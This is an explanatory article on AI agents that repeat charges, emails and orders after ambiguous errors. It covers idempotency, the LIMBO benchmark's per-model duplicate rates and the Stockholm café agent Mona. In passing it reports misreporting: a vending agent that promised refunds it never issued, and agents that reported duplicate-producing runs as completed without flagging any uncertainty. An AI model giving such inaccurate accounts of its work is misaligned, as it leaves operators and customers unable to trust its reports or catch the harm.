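# Duplicate orders, double sends and repeated payments caused by AI agent retries

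## What counts as a duplicate, and how an agent comes to make one

A duplicate effect is an action in the outside world that an AI agent carries out more often than its task required, such as a second charge on a customer's card, a second copy of an email, or a second order for the same goods. Many duplicates begin with a retry, which is a call sent because an earlier call for the same purpose seems to have failed. The retry finishes the job if the earlier call did fail, but repeats the action if that call succeeded and only its confirmation was lost. Programmers dealt with this problem in payment systems and web forms long before language models could use tools, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

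### The agent and its tools

An agent here means a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads the task, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. It acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests such as "charge this card". The harness, the software around the model, executes each request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. A harness may also retry a failed call without involving the model. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a plain loop of this kind and gave it office chores. One was to create a customer record, mark the customer as active and send exactly one welcome message.

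Looking up a customer's record twice does almost no harm, but sending the welcome message twice can matter because the message has a side effect, meaning it changes something outside the agent. A service that has carried out such an action normally replies with an acknowledgement. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues separate the "effect channel", through which an agent's action changes the world, from the "response channel", through which the agent learns of the change. They point out that earlier work on tool-using agents mostly assumed that the response accurately reported the effect.

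Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an engineering post from the payment company Stripe, lists three points at which a network call can fail. The connection may never open, in which case the client (the program making the request) can safely try again. It may break while the service is still working on the request. Or it may break after the service has finished but before the reply reaches the client. A client that sends a request and receives no reply usually can't tell which of the last two happened.

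An agent can still choose whether to risk a missed action or a duplicate. A client that sends a request once and never repeats it acts at most once, while a client that resends it until it gets a confirmation acts at least once. Both are simple to build, according to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud business. Acting exactly once, as paying a bill requires, is harder.

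### A charge of $120

Suppose a user asks an agent to charge a customer $120 for an invoice and email a receipt. Suppose also that the payment service doesn't check for repeated charges.

| Step | What happens | What the payment service has on record | What the agent has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests a charge of $120 | No charge | Its own request |
| 2 | The service charges the card | One charge, $120 | Nothing new |
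| 3 | The service replies, but the connection breaks | One charge, $120 | Nothing new |
| 4 | The harness stops waiting and reports a timeout | One charge, $120 | A timeout |
| 5 | The agent requests the charge again, and the service charges the card again | Two charges, $240 | Its second request |
| 6 | The second reply arrives | Two charges, $240 | One successful charge |
| 7 | The agent emails a receipt for $120 and reports the task as done | Two charges, $240 | One timeout, one charge, one receipt |

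The right-hand column is accurate, since there was a timeout and a later request did succeed. The payment service recorded no error either, because two valid requests for $120 look just like two purchases. The customer has been charged $240 but has a receipt for only $120, and the first person to notice will probably be whoever reads the card statement. The agent's closing report is unlikely to reveal the duplicate. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the test runs in which they had produced a duplicate.

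If the request in step 2 had never reached the service, the agent would still have seen a timeout at step 4, with the same wording and after the same delay, but charging again would have been right. In the original example, charging again is a mistake because the service has already recorded the first charge, which the agent has not seen. The agent could have found that charge by listing the customer's charges right after the timeout, then gone straight to the receipt. A query like this, made after a write to find out whether it took effect, is called a read-back. It works here because the charge is already recorded when the agent looks.

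### Making a repeat harmless

The older remedy is to let the client repeat a request and make sure the repeat does no damage. An operation is idempotent if executing it several times has the same effect as executing it once. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent by nature, but charging a card is not. Payment services make charges idempotent with an idempotency key, an identifier that the client creates for one operation and sends with the request. If the client has to retry, it sends the same key so that the service can match the repeat with the original.

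In the example, the agent would attach a key such as "invoice-1047-charge" at step 1 and again at step 5. The service has already completed a charge under that key, so it returns the stored result, as Leach describes for a lost reply. The agent still gets one timeout and one success, as in the table, but the customer pays only $120.

Stripe's developer guide, *Advanced error handling*, says that Stripe keeps an idempotency key for at least 24 hours and that reusing the key after Stripe has removed it can start a new operation. Reusing a key with changed parameters produces an error. A newer version of Stripe's API has a 30-day window instead. No finished web standard settles these details. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) propose one in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, but it was still a draft as of October 2026.

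All of this is part of the tool contract, meaning what a service guarantees about a call: whether it accepts a key, and whether and how soon a client can read the result back. Sending a key achieves nothing if the service ignores it. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), an experiment that injected faults into agents' tool actions, found that the protection it measured depended on the target honouring the identifier. It also found that suppressing duplicates did not reveal the outcome of an uncertain action, so a customer who was not charged twice may not have been charged at all.

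### Counting duplicates

The word "duplicate" needs a definition that gives two people the same count from the same log. Li provides one for LIMBO, a simulated set of services for testing agents, and it also applies to real services. For each action a task requires, the number of duplicate effects is x − r, where x is the number of times a service executed the action between the beginning and end of the task, and r is the number of times the task requires it. If x is smaller than r, the number of duplicate effects is zero.

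In the $120 example, the task requires one charge and the service executed two, so there is one duplicate. The receipt is counted separately, with one required and one sent. If charges and receipts were counted together, an agent that charged twice and forgot the receipt would appear correct, because the task requires two actions and the agent performed two. An agent achieves exactly-once success if every required action has happened and is still in effect at the end, no action has happened more times than required, and nothing unrelated has been harmed.

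Li counts a second charge as a duplicate even if the agent notices and refunds it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". This is reasonable, since a refund can take days to arrive, and the customer may not have enough money for something else in the meantime. Many actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone at all. The final balance also does not show whether the agent charged once, or charged twice and refunded the second charge. An agent that charged twice has a fault that will eventually affect an action it cannot undo.

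Counting executions alone treats an agent that refunds a duplicate charge the same as one that leaves the customer out of pocket, which would be a poor way to measure harm. Li therefore also counts the executions that have not been reversed by the end. If a service charges a customer twice, both counts are two, and a refund lowers the second to one. The first count describes how the agent behaved, while the second shows how many charges the customer is left with. A company deciding how much to compensate people would care mostly about the second.

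### Hard cases

An agent that orders 1,000 boxes of paper instead of 10 has made an expensive mistake, but not a duplicate, because the task required one order and the supplier executed one. The two errors need different remedies. An idempotency key would keep the supplier from executing the order twice, but it wouldn't correct the quantity. If the agent had instead placed ten separate orders of 10 boxes each, nine of them would be duplicates, even though the total would be only 100 boxes.

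The opposite case is a user who wants the same thing twice. In *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (2021), Malcolm Featonby, a principal engineer at AWS, describes a caller who asks Amazon to launch a rented virtual computer and then sends an identical request. The second request might be a retry, or the caller might want two identical machines, and the contents of the requests don't show which. Amazon's preferred solution is to have the caller supply an identifier, so that two requests with the same identifier count as one. If the caller wanted two machines and got two, r and x are both two and there is no duplicate. The value of r depends on what the user wanted, so comparing the requests can't determine it.

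What if the user says "try again"? It depends on what the user thinks has happened. A person who sees an error and tells the agent to try again normally wants one charge and believes there has been none. The instruction permits another attempt without raising the number of charges wanted, so if the first charge went through, the second is a duplicate. That a person asked for it bears on who is to blame, which the count leaves open. (A user who knows that the first order arrived and says "same again" has raised r to two.)

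An agent can also retry without good reason and cause no duplicate, because the first request happened to fail. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore scores whether the agent had grounds for the retry, such as an idempotency key's guarantee or proof that the first call never ran, separately from whether duplicates or omissions resulted. It replays each decision in every hidden situation that fits what the agent had seen, so that a lucky guess in one of them does not count as good judgement. A repeated request in a log counts as a duplicate only once the service's records confirm that both requests ran.

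Some repeats change nothing. MDN's *Idempotent*, a reference page for web developers, gives the example of deleting the same item twice. The first request removes it and the second typically gets a "not found" error, but the item is still gone. Since x counts changes in the world rather than requests, it stays at one, as it does when a payment service recognises a key and returns its stored reply. Setting a support ticket to "resolved" twice is also harmless, unless a colleague has reopened it in between. The late repeat then closes it again, which is a change nobody asked for.

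The definition is hardest to apply when the second call differs slightly from the first. A model that rewrites an email after a timeout may well change the subject line, but the customer has still received two receipts for one payment, and any sensible count should treat the second as a duplicate. Li handles this by describing the required effect rather than the exact text, for instance one post on each named platform that contains the release's version number. A reworded second post still fits that description, so it counts as a duplicate. By the same rule, a receipt sent to the wrong address is a separate error, and the email to the right address is the first proper execution. If a receipt with a typo is followed by a corrected one, somebody has to decide whether the first was good enough to count.

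### Where a repeat can start

The model is only one of several places where a second request can originate. Nottingham (2016), in *Retrying HTTP Requests*, a draft on the protocol that most web services use, distinguishes retries that a user sets off, retries that client software makes by itself, and replays in which the network delivers the same request again. An agent adds layers to this picture. From the bottom up, they are these:

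- The transport may deliver one request to the service twice. The agent then sees a single ordinary success, with no error to make it suspicious, and Nottingham notes that even the nearest client program may have no sign that a replay has occurred.
- The client library, the ready-made code through which a program talks to a service, may retry on its own. Stripe's libraries do so and can generate idempotency keys for the purpose.
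- The harness, or a layer of software inside it, may run a failed tool call again before the model hears of the failure.
- The model may read an error and write a second call.
- A scheduler or another system that starts agent runs may start the same run twice.
- A person may press a button again or repeat an instruction.

The HTTP rules that Nottingham quotes forbid a client from automatically repeating a non-idempotent request unless it can tell that the repeat is safe or that the original never took effect. He found that software applied these rules inconsistently and concluded that web applications could not rely on them to prevent a request from arriving twice. Li tested a careless retry layer by wrapping an agent's tools in code that retried timeouts and server errors up to three times, as many client libraries do by default. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The second execution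 finished before the model received any result, so the model could not prevent it.

Each layer is also poor at detecting repeats made by another. A library that retries inside one call can reuse the key it generated for that call, but when the model writes a second call, the library may treat it as a new request and generate a new key. Stripe therefore tells developers whose software retries across separate calls to create a key for the operation, store it, and send it with every attempt. A customer who clicks "buy" twice causes the same problem, and Stripe suggests deriving the key from the shopping cart so that it stays the same for every click.

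An automatic retry can also come from the system that triggers the agent. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes an incident on 1 May 2026 in which an outside system sent a message to start an agent run. The run started, but a proxy server returned an error in place of the reply, and eight seconds later the outside system sent a byte-for-byte identical message. Without protection, the second message could have started a second run, in which each individual tool call might have been correct. The developers responded by keeping a record of each message for 30 seconds and answering any identical message from the same sender with the original reply. This catches a retry after eight seconds but would miss one after a minute, and it would also discard a deliberate second request if it was identical and arrived within the 30 seconds.

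A repeated action can get through for several reasons, wherever it started. The agent may take an error as proof that nothing happened. It may check first, but too early for the original action to be visible. It may send the repeat in a form that the service cannot match with the original. The record of a completed action may be lost in compaction, when the harness replaces earlier parts of the history with a summary. A run that resumes after a crash may reissue a call that had already gone through.

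## Reported cases, and why so few are confirmed

News stories about agents that waste money usually don't make clear whether the agent did the same thing twice. Confirming a duplicate requires evidence that a user or operator wanted an action once and that a service executed it at least twice. Finding the cause also requires a record of why the second call went out.

The evidence for these points is in different places. The intention is stated in the instructions or known only to whoever gave them. The executions are in the service's records, such as invoices or a list of charges. The reason for the second call is normally in the agent's trace, the log of everything the model read and wrote, but if a client library repeated the call by itself, only that library's log will show it.

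In the $120 example, the invoice and card statement would prove that the customer paid twice for one thing. They wouldn't show whether the model had misread a timeout or a library had retried the request without reporting it to the model. The customer can get a refund either way, but the developer needs to know which fault occurred because each needs a different fix. An account with no log, date or named service is even weaker evidence, and remains unconfirmed even if it sounds plausible.

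### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs is a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real money and real tools. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. According to AP (2026), Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Human baristas make the coffee, while Mona hires them, messages them and orders supplies from wholesalers. When AP reported on the café in May, it had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-off setup costs. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at the time.

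Its purchases included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. The baristas displayed the oddest ones on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame. The café has never sold nearly enough to need such quantities. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was recording fewer than ten customer purchases on most days. At that rate, with one napkin per purchase, 6,000 napkins would last more than a year and a half.

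An absurd quantity isn't evidence of a repeated order. Business Today (2026), drawing on a visitor's account of the café, mentions one delivery of 3,000 gloves. This suggests a single order, although the supplier could have packed two together. If it was a single order, the error was in the quantity, as with the 1,000 boxes of paper.

The evidence for repeated orders is mainly Andon Labs' own explanation of what went wrong. Hanna Petersson, a member of its technical staff, told AP that the ordering problems were likely due to Mona's limited context window, the amount of text that the model can take into account. Once an old order is outside that window, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". If she is right, Mona could order napkins, lose the record of that order after several days of messages, and order napkins again because nothing in its context window shows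 that any are coming. The second order would be a duplicate but not a retry, because Mona wouldn't be responding to an apparent failure.

Petersson's view deserves more weight than an outsider's guess because her company runs the agent and can read its trace. But she was more certain that the agent forgot things than that this played a role in the bad orders, which she called only likely. AP's report also gives no example of Mona forgetting an order and placing it again.

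Some of the strange purchases have explanations other than forgetting. In a post about the café quoted by Willison (2026), Andon Labs explains that Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because the fresh ones were spoiling too fast. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. An agent that remembered all its orders could have made both mistakes. Business Today's general explanation is that the agent orders more when in doubt. That would explain the napkins and gloves about as well as forgetting does, and nobody has published the orders that would show which explanation is right.

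Restocking also makes it hard to say what the operator intended. An instruction to charge an invoice calls for one charge, but an instruction to run a café doesn't call for any particular number of napkin orders. A second order is a mistake if the first lot is still in the cupboard or on its way, but not if it has run out. To count duplicates, an investigator would need to know what the café had in stock and on order each time Mona bought something.

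### Ten orders in 48 hours

One episode comes closer to a duplicate. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which draws on Andon Labs' post of 4 May, reports that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. The fees suggest that the supplier accepted the orders, so the evidence that several orders went through is stronger here than for the napkins. The article doesn't list what the orders contained, so the number of duplicates is unknown.

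| If the ten orders were for | Number of duplicates | What Mona did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same goods each time, which the café needed once | Nine | Repeated an order, for an unknown reason |
| Ten different products, each of which the café needed | None | Failed to combine them into one delivery |
| Fresh supplies each time the baristas reported a new shortage | None | Planned badly |
| Nine different products, one of which Mona ordered twice | One | Repeated one order and failed to combine the rest |

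The delivery fees could be the same in every row. If the $106 covers all ten orders, it comes to $10.60 per order, which is the price of ordering separately, regardless of what was in the boxes.

Ten orders in 48 hours are about five hours apart on average. If forgetting caused them, as in Petersson's explanation, each order must have dropped out of Mona's context within a few hours. This is possible for an agent that reads emails and staff messages all day, but the reports don't cover how quickly Mona's context filled up. Business Today mentions that Mona operates in 30-minute cycles, which would give it about 96 occasions to place an order in 48 hours. An agent that placed a separate order for each shortage as soon as it noticed one could have placed ten orders without forgetting anything.

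Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times, and the café then had to place emergency orders through a more expensive grocery delivery service, PYMNTS reports. If the wholesaler never supplied the goods, an emergency order for them was the first purchase to go through and not a duplicate, though it may look like a second purchase. The café would have had a duplicate if the wholesaler had accepted a late order and both deliveries had arrived, which the article doesn't report.

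Mona may also have sent repeated messages. In the passage that Willison quotes, Andon Labs writes that after a mistake Mona often sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. An email that repeated an earlier cancellation to the same supplier would be a duplicate, even if Mona reworded it, but an email to a different supplier or one with new information would not. The passage doesn't describe individual emails, so it isn't clear whether any were duplicates.

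None of these episodes meets the standard for a confirmed case, although some may well have involved duplicates. Andon Labs could probably check Mona's orders for duplicates by matching the supplier's ten invoices with Mona's trace. The invoices would show whether any product appeared twice, and the trace would show whether Mona could still see the earlier order when it placed the later one.

### How a guess turns into a fact

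Some retellings make the café case look better confirmed than it is. *Sechstausend Servietten und kein Toaster* ("Six thousand napkins and no toaster"), an article on the German website Dr. Web, says that Mona forgets it has already ordered napkins three times and orders them again. The article credits the explanation to Petersson's interview with AP. But AP's report doesn't specify how many times Mona ordered napkins, and Petersson's quoted remarks don't mention napkins. Someone seems to have turned her general explanation into a specific history.

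The same article opens with an agent that buys six months' worth of stock all at once, and says that exactly this happened in Stockholm. If so, the napkins came from one big order, and the agent had no earlier order to forget. Dr. Web also blames forgetting for the eggs, although they were a mistake because there was no stove.

The number of articles about the café is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is, because several of them trace back to Andon Labs. PYMNTS and Willison both rely on the company's post, Dr. Web relies on AP, and AP's explanation of the orders comes from an Andon Labs employee. Business Today describes a visitor who heard about the over-ordering from the café's staff, who are a partly separate source. The staff could confirm that too much arrived, but unpacking a box of gloves wouldn't show them why the agent ordered it.

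### Other records of agents at work

Before the café, Andon Labs had agents running vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven of the machines, in the offices of AI and AI-related companies, where agents chose the stock, the prices and the suppliers. Andon Labs might help with ordering for a fee if an agent asked. A person handling an order may notice that the same one came in the day before, so an agent that often repeats orders could still have a purchase history without duplicates.

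An agent's account of its actions can't replace the service's records. In an earlier vending-machine simulation by Andon Labs, the agent told customers that it would issue refunds but never did, according to AP. An investigator who trusted those messages would have counted refunds that didn't exist. Likewise, an agent may apologize for a duplicate payment that it never made.

Incident databases are limited in a different way, because they file cases by the harm their editors consider most important. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents, covers the café in *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026). The entry is chiefly about labour rights and mentions "operational inefficiencies" only in general terms. Even if nine of the ten orders turned out to be duplicates, someone searching the database for repeated purchases could easily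 miss them.

Engineering reports tend to be better evidence of causes than news stories, because engineers often publish the relevant log entries. That is why the repeated message of 1 May 2026, described earlier, has a clear explanation. But the message was a request to start an agent run, so the incident alone doesn't prove that anything was bought or paid for twice.

### Rare, or just unseen?

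Confirmed cases may be few because duplicates are rare, or because people don't notice them. Both are probably true to some extent, but there is too little public information to show which matters more.

The evidence that duplicates are rare comes from simulation. In Li's LIMBO tests, runs without an injected fault produced no duplicates. When the error was unambiguous, such as a notice that the service was receiving too many requests, agents produced duplicates in only 0.4% of runs. The study's high rates come from faults that Li deliberately introduced to leave the outcome unclear or deliver a request twice. In ordinary use, most calls presumably get a prompt and accurate reply, so an agent could work for a long time before a fault led to a duplicate.

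This reassurance doesn't apply to an agent like Mona. Li's study used short to medium-length tasks, and Li notes that longer ones bring kinds of failure it didn't cover. If Petersson is right, Mona's trouble comes from running for weeks and losing track of its purchases, which can happen even when every supplier's website works.

The evidence that duplicates go unseen is stronger. At the end of each LIMBO run, the agent reported the status of the task and listed any operation whose outcome it considered uncertain. As noted earlier, agents reported success in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate (1,279 runs, 95% confidence interval 78% to 96%). In 80% of those runs the agent also listed nothing as uncertain, so a manager who relied on the report would have had no reason to look further.

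When an agent charged a customer twice, it often had no idea that there had been a second execution, and "completed" was true as far as it goes because the customer had been charged. These reports therefore don't show that the agents were covering up. The 80% figure is more troubling, because an agent that sees a timeout and tries again does have something uncertain to report. In some of these runs, however, the transport delivered a request twice without any error, so the agent had no uncertainty to report.

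If the agent doesn't report a duplicate, somebody else has to notice it. A duplicate order of napkins is easy to notice because it takes up space and a barista has to unpack it. A duplicate email is easier to miss, since the recipient may delete it and may not know that an agent sent it. A shop that spots two identical orders may cancel one before it ships, and a customer who complains may get a refund the same day. Neither side then has much reason to publicize the mistake. The cases that reach the news are therefore likely to be the bulky and funny ones, which are not necessarily the most common.

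Card dispute records would also miss many duplicates. A customer has to notice the second charge and then go to the bank, when it is often easier to ask the shop. The bank would also need to know that an agent made the purchase. If disputes stayed flat while agents did more of the shopping, that would be some evidence against a large rise in costly duplicates, but little evidence about small ones or repeated messages.

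### Who pays

In Stockholm, the operator, Andon Labs, pays for Mona's mistakes because Mona spends its money, but Willison objects that suppliers and officials who never agreed to take part also lose time dealing with them. It is less clear who pays when a consumer's agent buys something twice. The shop has received two valid orders and can reasonably expect payment for both, so the buyer may have to rely on the shop's returns policy or on whatever the agent's provider has promised. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts, but it generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it and hasn't told the bank to stop that person's transfers. How this applies to a software agent is unsettled. If a bank treats the agent like a friend who borrowed the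 card, the consumer may have to pay for the second purchase or recover the money from someone other than the bank.

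## Reading an error as proof that nothing happened

An agent that takes an error as proof that an email didn't go out will send it again, and the recipient may get two copies. This mistake is easier to study in a simulation than in real life, because researchers can decide whether the first email goes out and show the agent the same error either way.

### Which errors rule out an execution

Some errors do prove that nothing happened. Web services answer requests with numbered status codes. A 400 normally means that the service rejected the request as malformed, perhaps because a field had the wrong name. A 429 means that the service refused the request because the client had sent too many. An agent can correct and resend a malformed request, or resend a refused one later, without risking a duplicate.

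A timeout shows only that the caller stopped waiting. A 500 (internal server error) shows that something went wrong on the server, but not at what point. A payment service might charge a card, crash while saving the receipt number, and return a 500 even though the charge went through. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues warn against retrying blindly after ambiguous failures like these.

Li's LIMBO tests include errors that settle the matter and errors that leave it open:

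| What the agent sees | Did the action take effect? | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| 400, because the service has renamed a field | No | Correct the request and send it |
| 429, too many requests | No | Wait, then send it again |
| 503, temporarily unavailable | No | Wait, then send it again |
| 503 that persists | No | Stop and report the problem |
| 500 | Yes or no | Check, and resend only if the action is missing |
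| Timeout | Yes, no or not yet | Check first, though a check can come too early |
| Timeout on a batch of items | For some of the items | Check, and send only the missing items |

Errors on batch requests are easy to misread because part of the batch may have gone through. In one LIMBO task, the agent adds four rows to a database with a single request, and the fault lets the service insert the first two before the agent sees a timeout. An agent that assumes the whole batch failed will resend all four and end up with six rows, two of them duplicates, while one that assumes the whole batch succeeded will leave two rows out.

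Status codes are less dependable on the real web than in LIMBO. A 503 in LIMBO always means that the service didn't execute the request, but a real 503 may come from a proxy server that had already passed the request on, much as in the incident of 1 May 2026 described earlier. A code's usual meaning is therefore a good guide, but it doesn't prove that nothing happened. Liu and colleagues apply a stricter test to a retry without a valid key, because the evidence must show both that the earlier request hasn't taken effect and that it won't do so later.

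### When two outcomes look the same

Li calls two outcomes observation-equivalent if the agent can't tell them apart from what it sees. The reply o must be equally likely under both outcomes s and s′, so that P(o | s) = P(o | s′), and any query the agent makes before the action becomes visible must return the same result under both. After a timeout, a request that never ran, one that ran but lost its acknowledgement, and one that is still on its way are observation-equivalent.

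The second condition allows the equivalence to end. In the $120 example, it ends as soon as the agent lists the customer's charges, unless the charge takes a few minutes to appear. In that case, the agent could read the list and learn nothing new.

Until the agent has more evidence, it can't act differently depending on whether the action ran. Suppose it retries without checking after a fraction q of timeouts, and the original action had run in a fraction p of those cases. If the service doesn't block repeats, the agent causes duplicates in a fraction pq of all timeouts. Thinking harder about the timeout's wording can lower q, but the agent will then hold back just as often when the task needs a retry.

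Blind retrying can look like a sound habit when most timeouts are real failures. Suppose the action went through in 5 of every 100 timeouts. An agent that always retries gets 95 right and makes 5 duplicates, which a developer who watches it for an afternoon may never see. An agent that never retries makes no duplicates but leaves 95 jobs undone. To do better than either, the agent has to check whether the action went through, use an idempotency key, or ask someone who knows.

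An agent misreads an error when it treats a reply that leaves the outcome open as proof that the action didn't happen. This is a misreading even if no duplicate follows. Retrying after a timeout isn't always a misreading, because the agent may have first checked whether the action went through, or decided that a customer would rather get two receipts than none. A log of tool calls records whether the agent checked but not what it believed, so experiments count unchecked repeats and duplicates.

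### How LIMBO works

LIMBO's six services handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Li wrote twelve kinds of task for them, such as billing two or three customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance department by email. The experiments covered nine models from five companies and 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at one task. The main experiment included 7,484 of these episodes and ran every model in the same plain loop with a limit of 40 tool calls.

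In a typical episode, LIMBO picks one of the writes the task requires and attaches one of twelve fault modes to it. Several of these modes come in pairs. For example, the service ignores an email request in one mode and sends the email in the other, but in both the agent receives a byte-identical timeout after the same delay on the simulated clock. Every model faces the same task with the same fault, so a difference between two models isn't due to one having easier conditions.

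To find out what happened, the agent can query most of the services, although some take a few minutes to show recent changes. It can also wait, or ask a simulated human operator who knows the truth and answers after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, a program compares the task's requirements with a ledger of everything the services executed. No language model acts as a judge, so an agent can't improve its score by describing its work well.

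Li first checked the setup with scripted agents. A script that repeated every failed call made duplicates only where the first call had run, as expected. The real models were then compared on matched episodes that differed only in whether the timed-out action had run. A model's first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of these pairs, while two runs of the same episode agreed 82% of the time. The models therefore showed no sign of picking up a clue from the replies about whether the action had run.

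### Timeouts, server errors and the gap between models

The strongest models rarely make duplicates after a plain lost acknowledgement, where the action ran but the agent saw a timeout. The six of the nine models that Li classes as frontier made a duplicate in 0.5% of these episodes combined, and they nearly always queried the service before doing anything else. When they saw a 500 error for an action that had run, they made duplicates in 8% of episodes. Two weaker models, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, made duplicates in 18% of the lost-acknowledgement episodes and 47% of those with a misleading 500.

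The table combines lost acknowledgements, misleading 500s and half-finished batches into one rate for each model. In all three cases, an immediate check can reveal what happened, at least when the service shows new records at once. The last column covers cases where the action had not run and the agent needed to retry.

| Model | Episodes with a duplicate when the action had run (95% interval) | Tasks completed when it had not run |
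|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% (0–9) | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% (0–9) | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% (0–10) | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% (0–9) | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% (6–29) | 100% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% (4–24) | 100% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% (28–59) | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% (11–37) | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% (68–92) | 98% |

Li had only limited access to GPT-4.1 and completed 87% of its planned episodes, so the pooled figures exclude it. The missing episodes alone can't easily explain its rate of 83%, and the model seems to simply try again.

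The frontier group's averages don't show how much its six models differ. Four are at 0% or 1%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 are above 10%. Hardly any of those two models' duplicates can have come from timeouts on single actions. The group's rate there was 0.5%, so even if one model had made every such mistake, its rate there would have been only about 3%. The rest must come from 500s and half-finished batches. The 0% rates are also uncertain, with intervals that reach about 9%. Episodes of the same kind of task tend to turn out alike, and with only twelve kinds of task, a hundred episodes carry less information than a hundred independent trials would.

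The right-hand column shows that the strong models retried when they needed to, so their low duplicate rates can't be explained by giving up. Across the models in the pooled figures, when a timeout or 500 meant that nothing had run, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and made duplicates in 0.6%.

Models cope better with timeouts than with 500s, perhaps because a timeout is obviously a missing answer, whereas a 500 looks like a negative one. Li remarks that frontier models have absorbed the "distributed-systems folklore that a timeout is not a failure", but there is no equally familiar saying about 500s. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but the gap appeared again in a second experiment with four of the models, where the duplicate rate was 9% for lost acknowledgements, 21% for misleading 500s and 25% for half-finished batches.

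One of Li's published traces is a simple example of this mistake. GPT-5.4 mini had to announce a software release and email the release team. It published its posts, created a ticket and sent the email. The email call returned a 500 error, although the message had gone out. The agent's next call sent the same email to the same address and succeeded, and the agent reported the task as completed without ever checking the Sent folder.

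Checking the Sent folder might not have prevented a duplicate, because LIMBO can take two minutes to show a new message there. Some agents checked, found nothing and sent a second copy. The rates above include their duplicates, even though these agents hadn't assumed from the error alone that the first send had failed. They leave out unchecked retries that did no harm because the agent had attached an idempotency key or the operation was safe to repeat. The rates are therefore a fair guide to which models are careful, but only a rough measure of how often a model misreads an error.

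Li also estimated how much each factor contributed to the differences in duplicates. For faults that a check can resolve, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation that the factors could explain, and the tool contract for 30%. The harness hardly mattered. When Li ran the GPT and Claude models inside three commercial harnesses, they made duplicates in at most 2% of the episodes in which the action had run and a check could show it. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranged from 8% to 16% depending on the harness, compared with 12% in the plain loop. For this cause of duplicates, replacing a weak model with a strong one is effective.

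### What the agent has been told

Every task in the main experiment ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Most people just write "email finance a summary" and assume that only one will be sent. Li therefore reran part of the experiment with six models and without the sentence. On faults that a check could resolve, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%, far more than chance would explain. The rate rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier models.

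The figures in the table are therefore probably too low for ordinary instructions, particularly for cheap models. The sentence also seems to do no harm. When the action hadn't run and the agent needed to retry, agents completed the task 98% of the time with the sentence and 100% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer who uses a cheaper model may as well include it.

A more direct approach is to tell the model how to read errors. Li added a short set of rules to the prompt, beginning with a warning that a timeout, a dropped connection or a server error doesn't mean the action failed. In another condition, the agent received a message after each error with instructions to "think step by step about why it failed" and choose its next action. The percentages below are duplicate rates over all the faults in that experiment, including some that the agent couldn't have resolved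 by reading the error carefully.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With rules about errors | With a request to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 23% | 29% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 40% | 32% | 42% |

The rules helped the weakest model most and did nothing for the strongest two, which had presumably already learned them. Reflection helped none of the four models. Its wording may be part of the reason, since asking a model to think about "why it failed" assumes that it failed. The increases are small and could be noise, but a developer who wants an agent to reflect after an error would do better to ask it whether the action took effect.

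Tool descriptions also affect how often agents create duplicates. In LIMBO, they include notes on reading delays, such as that a new post on one platform can take up to three minutes to appear in the list. When Li removed these notes, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in 216 matched episodes. Without the note, an agent may take an empty list as proof that its post never went out, which is much the same mistake as taking an error as proof, made one step later. Adding an explicit warning that a write wasn't idempotent didn't help, and the rate went from 22% to 24%. Two rewordings of the system prompt left it at 21% and 22%, so the models weren't reacting to every change of phrasing. The notes on delays gave the models a fact they couldn't have worked out, while the warning mostly repeated what a competent model would assume about sending an email.

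### Actions that cannot be undone

A careful person checks more thoroughly before repeating something irreversible. An accidental social media post can be deleted, but an email can't be recalled. If agents weighed the consequences this way, unchecked repeats would be less common for emails than for posts.

Li found no sign that agents check more often before repeating irreversible actions than reversible ones. After an ambiguous error, agents repeated an irreversible action without checking in 9.6% of episodes and a reversible one in 6.3%. The difference isn't statistically reliable, because its 90% interval runs from 1.6 percentage points fewer unchecked repeats for irreversible actions to 8.5 points more.

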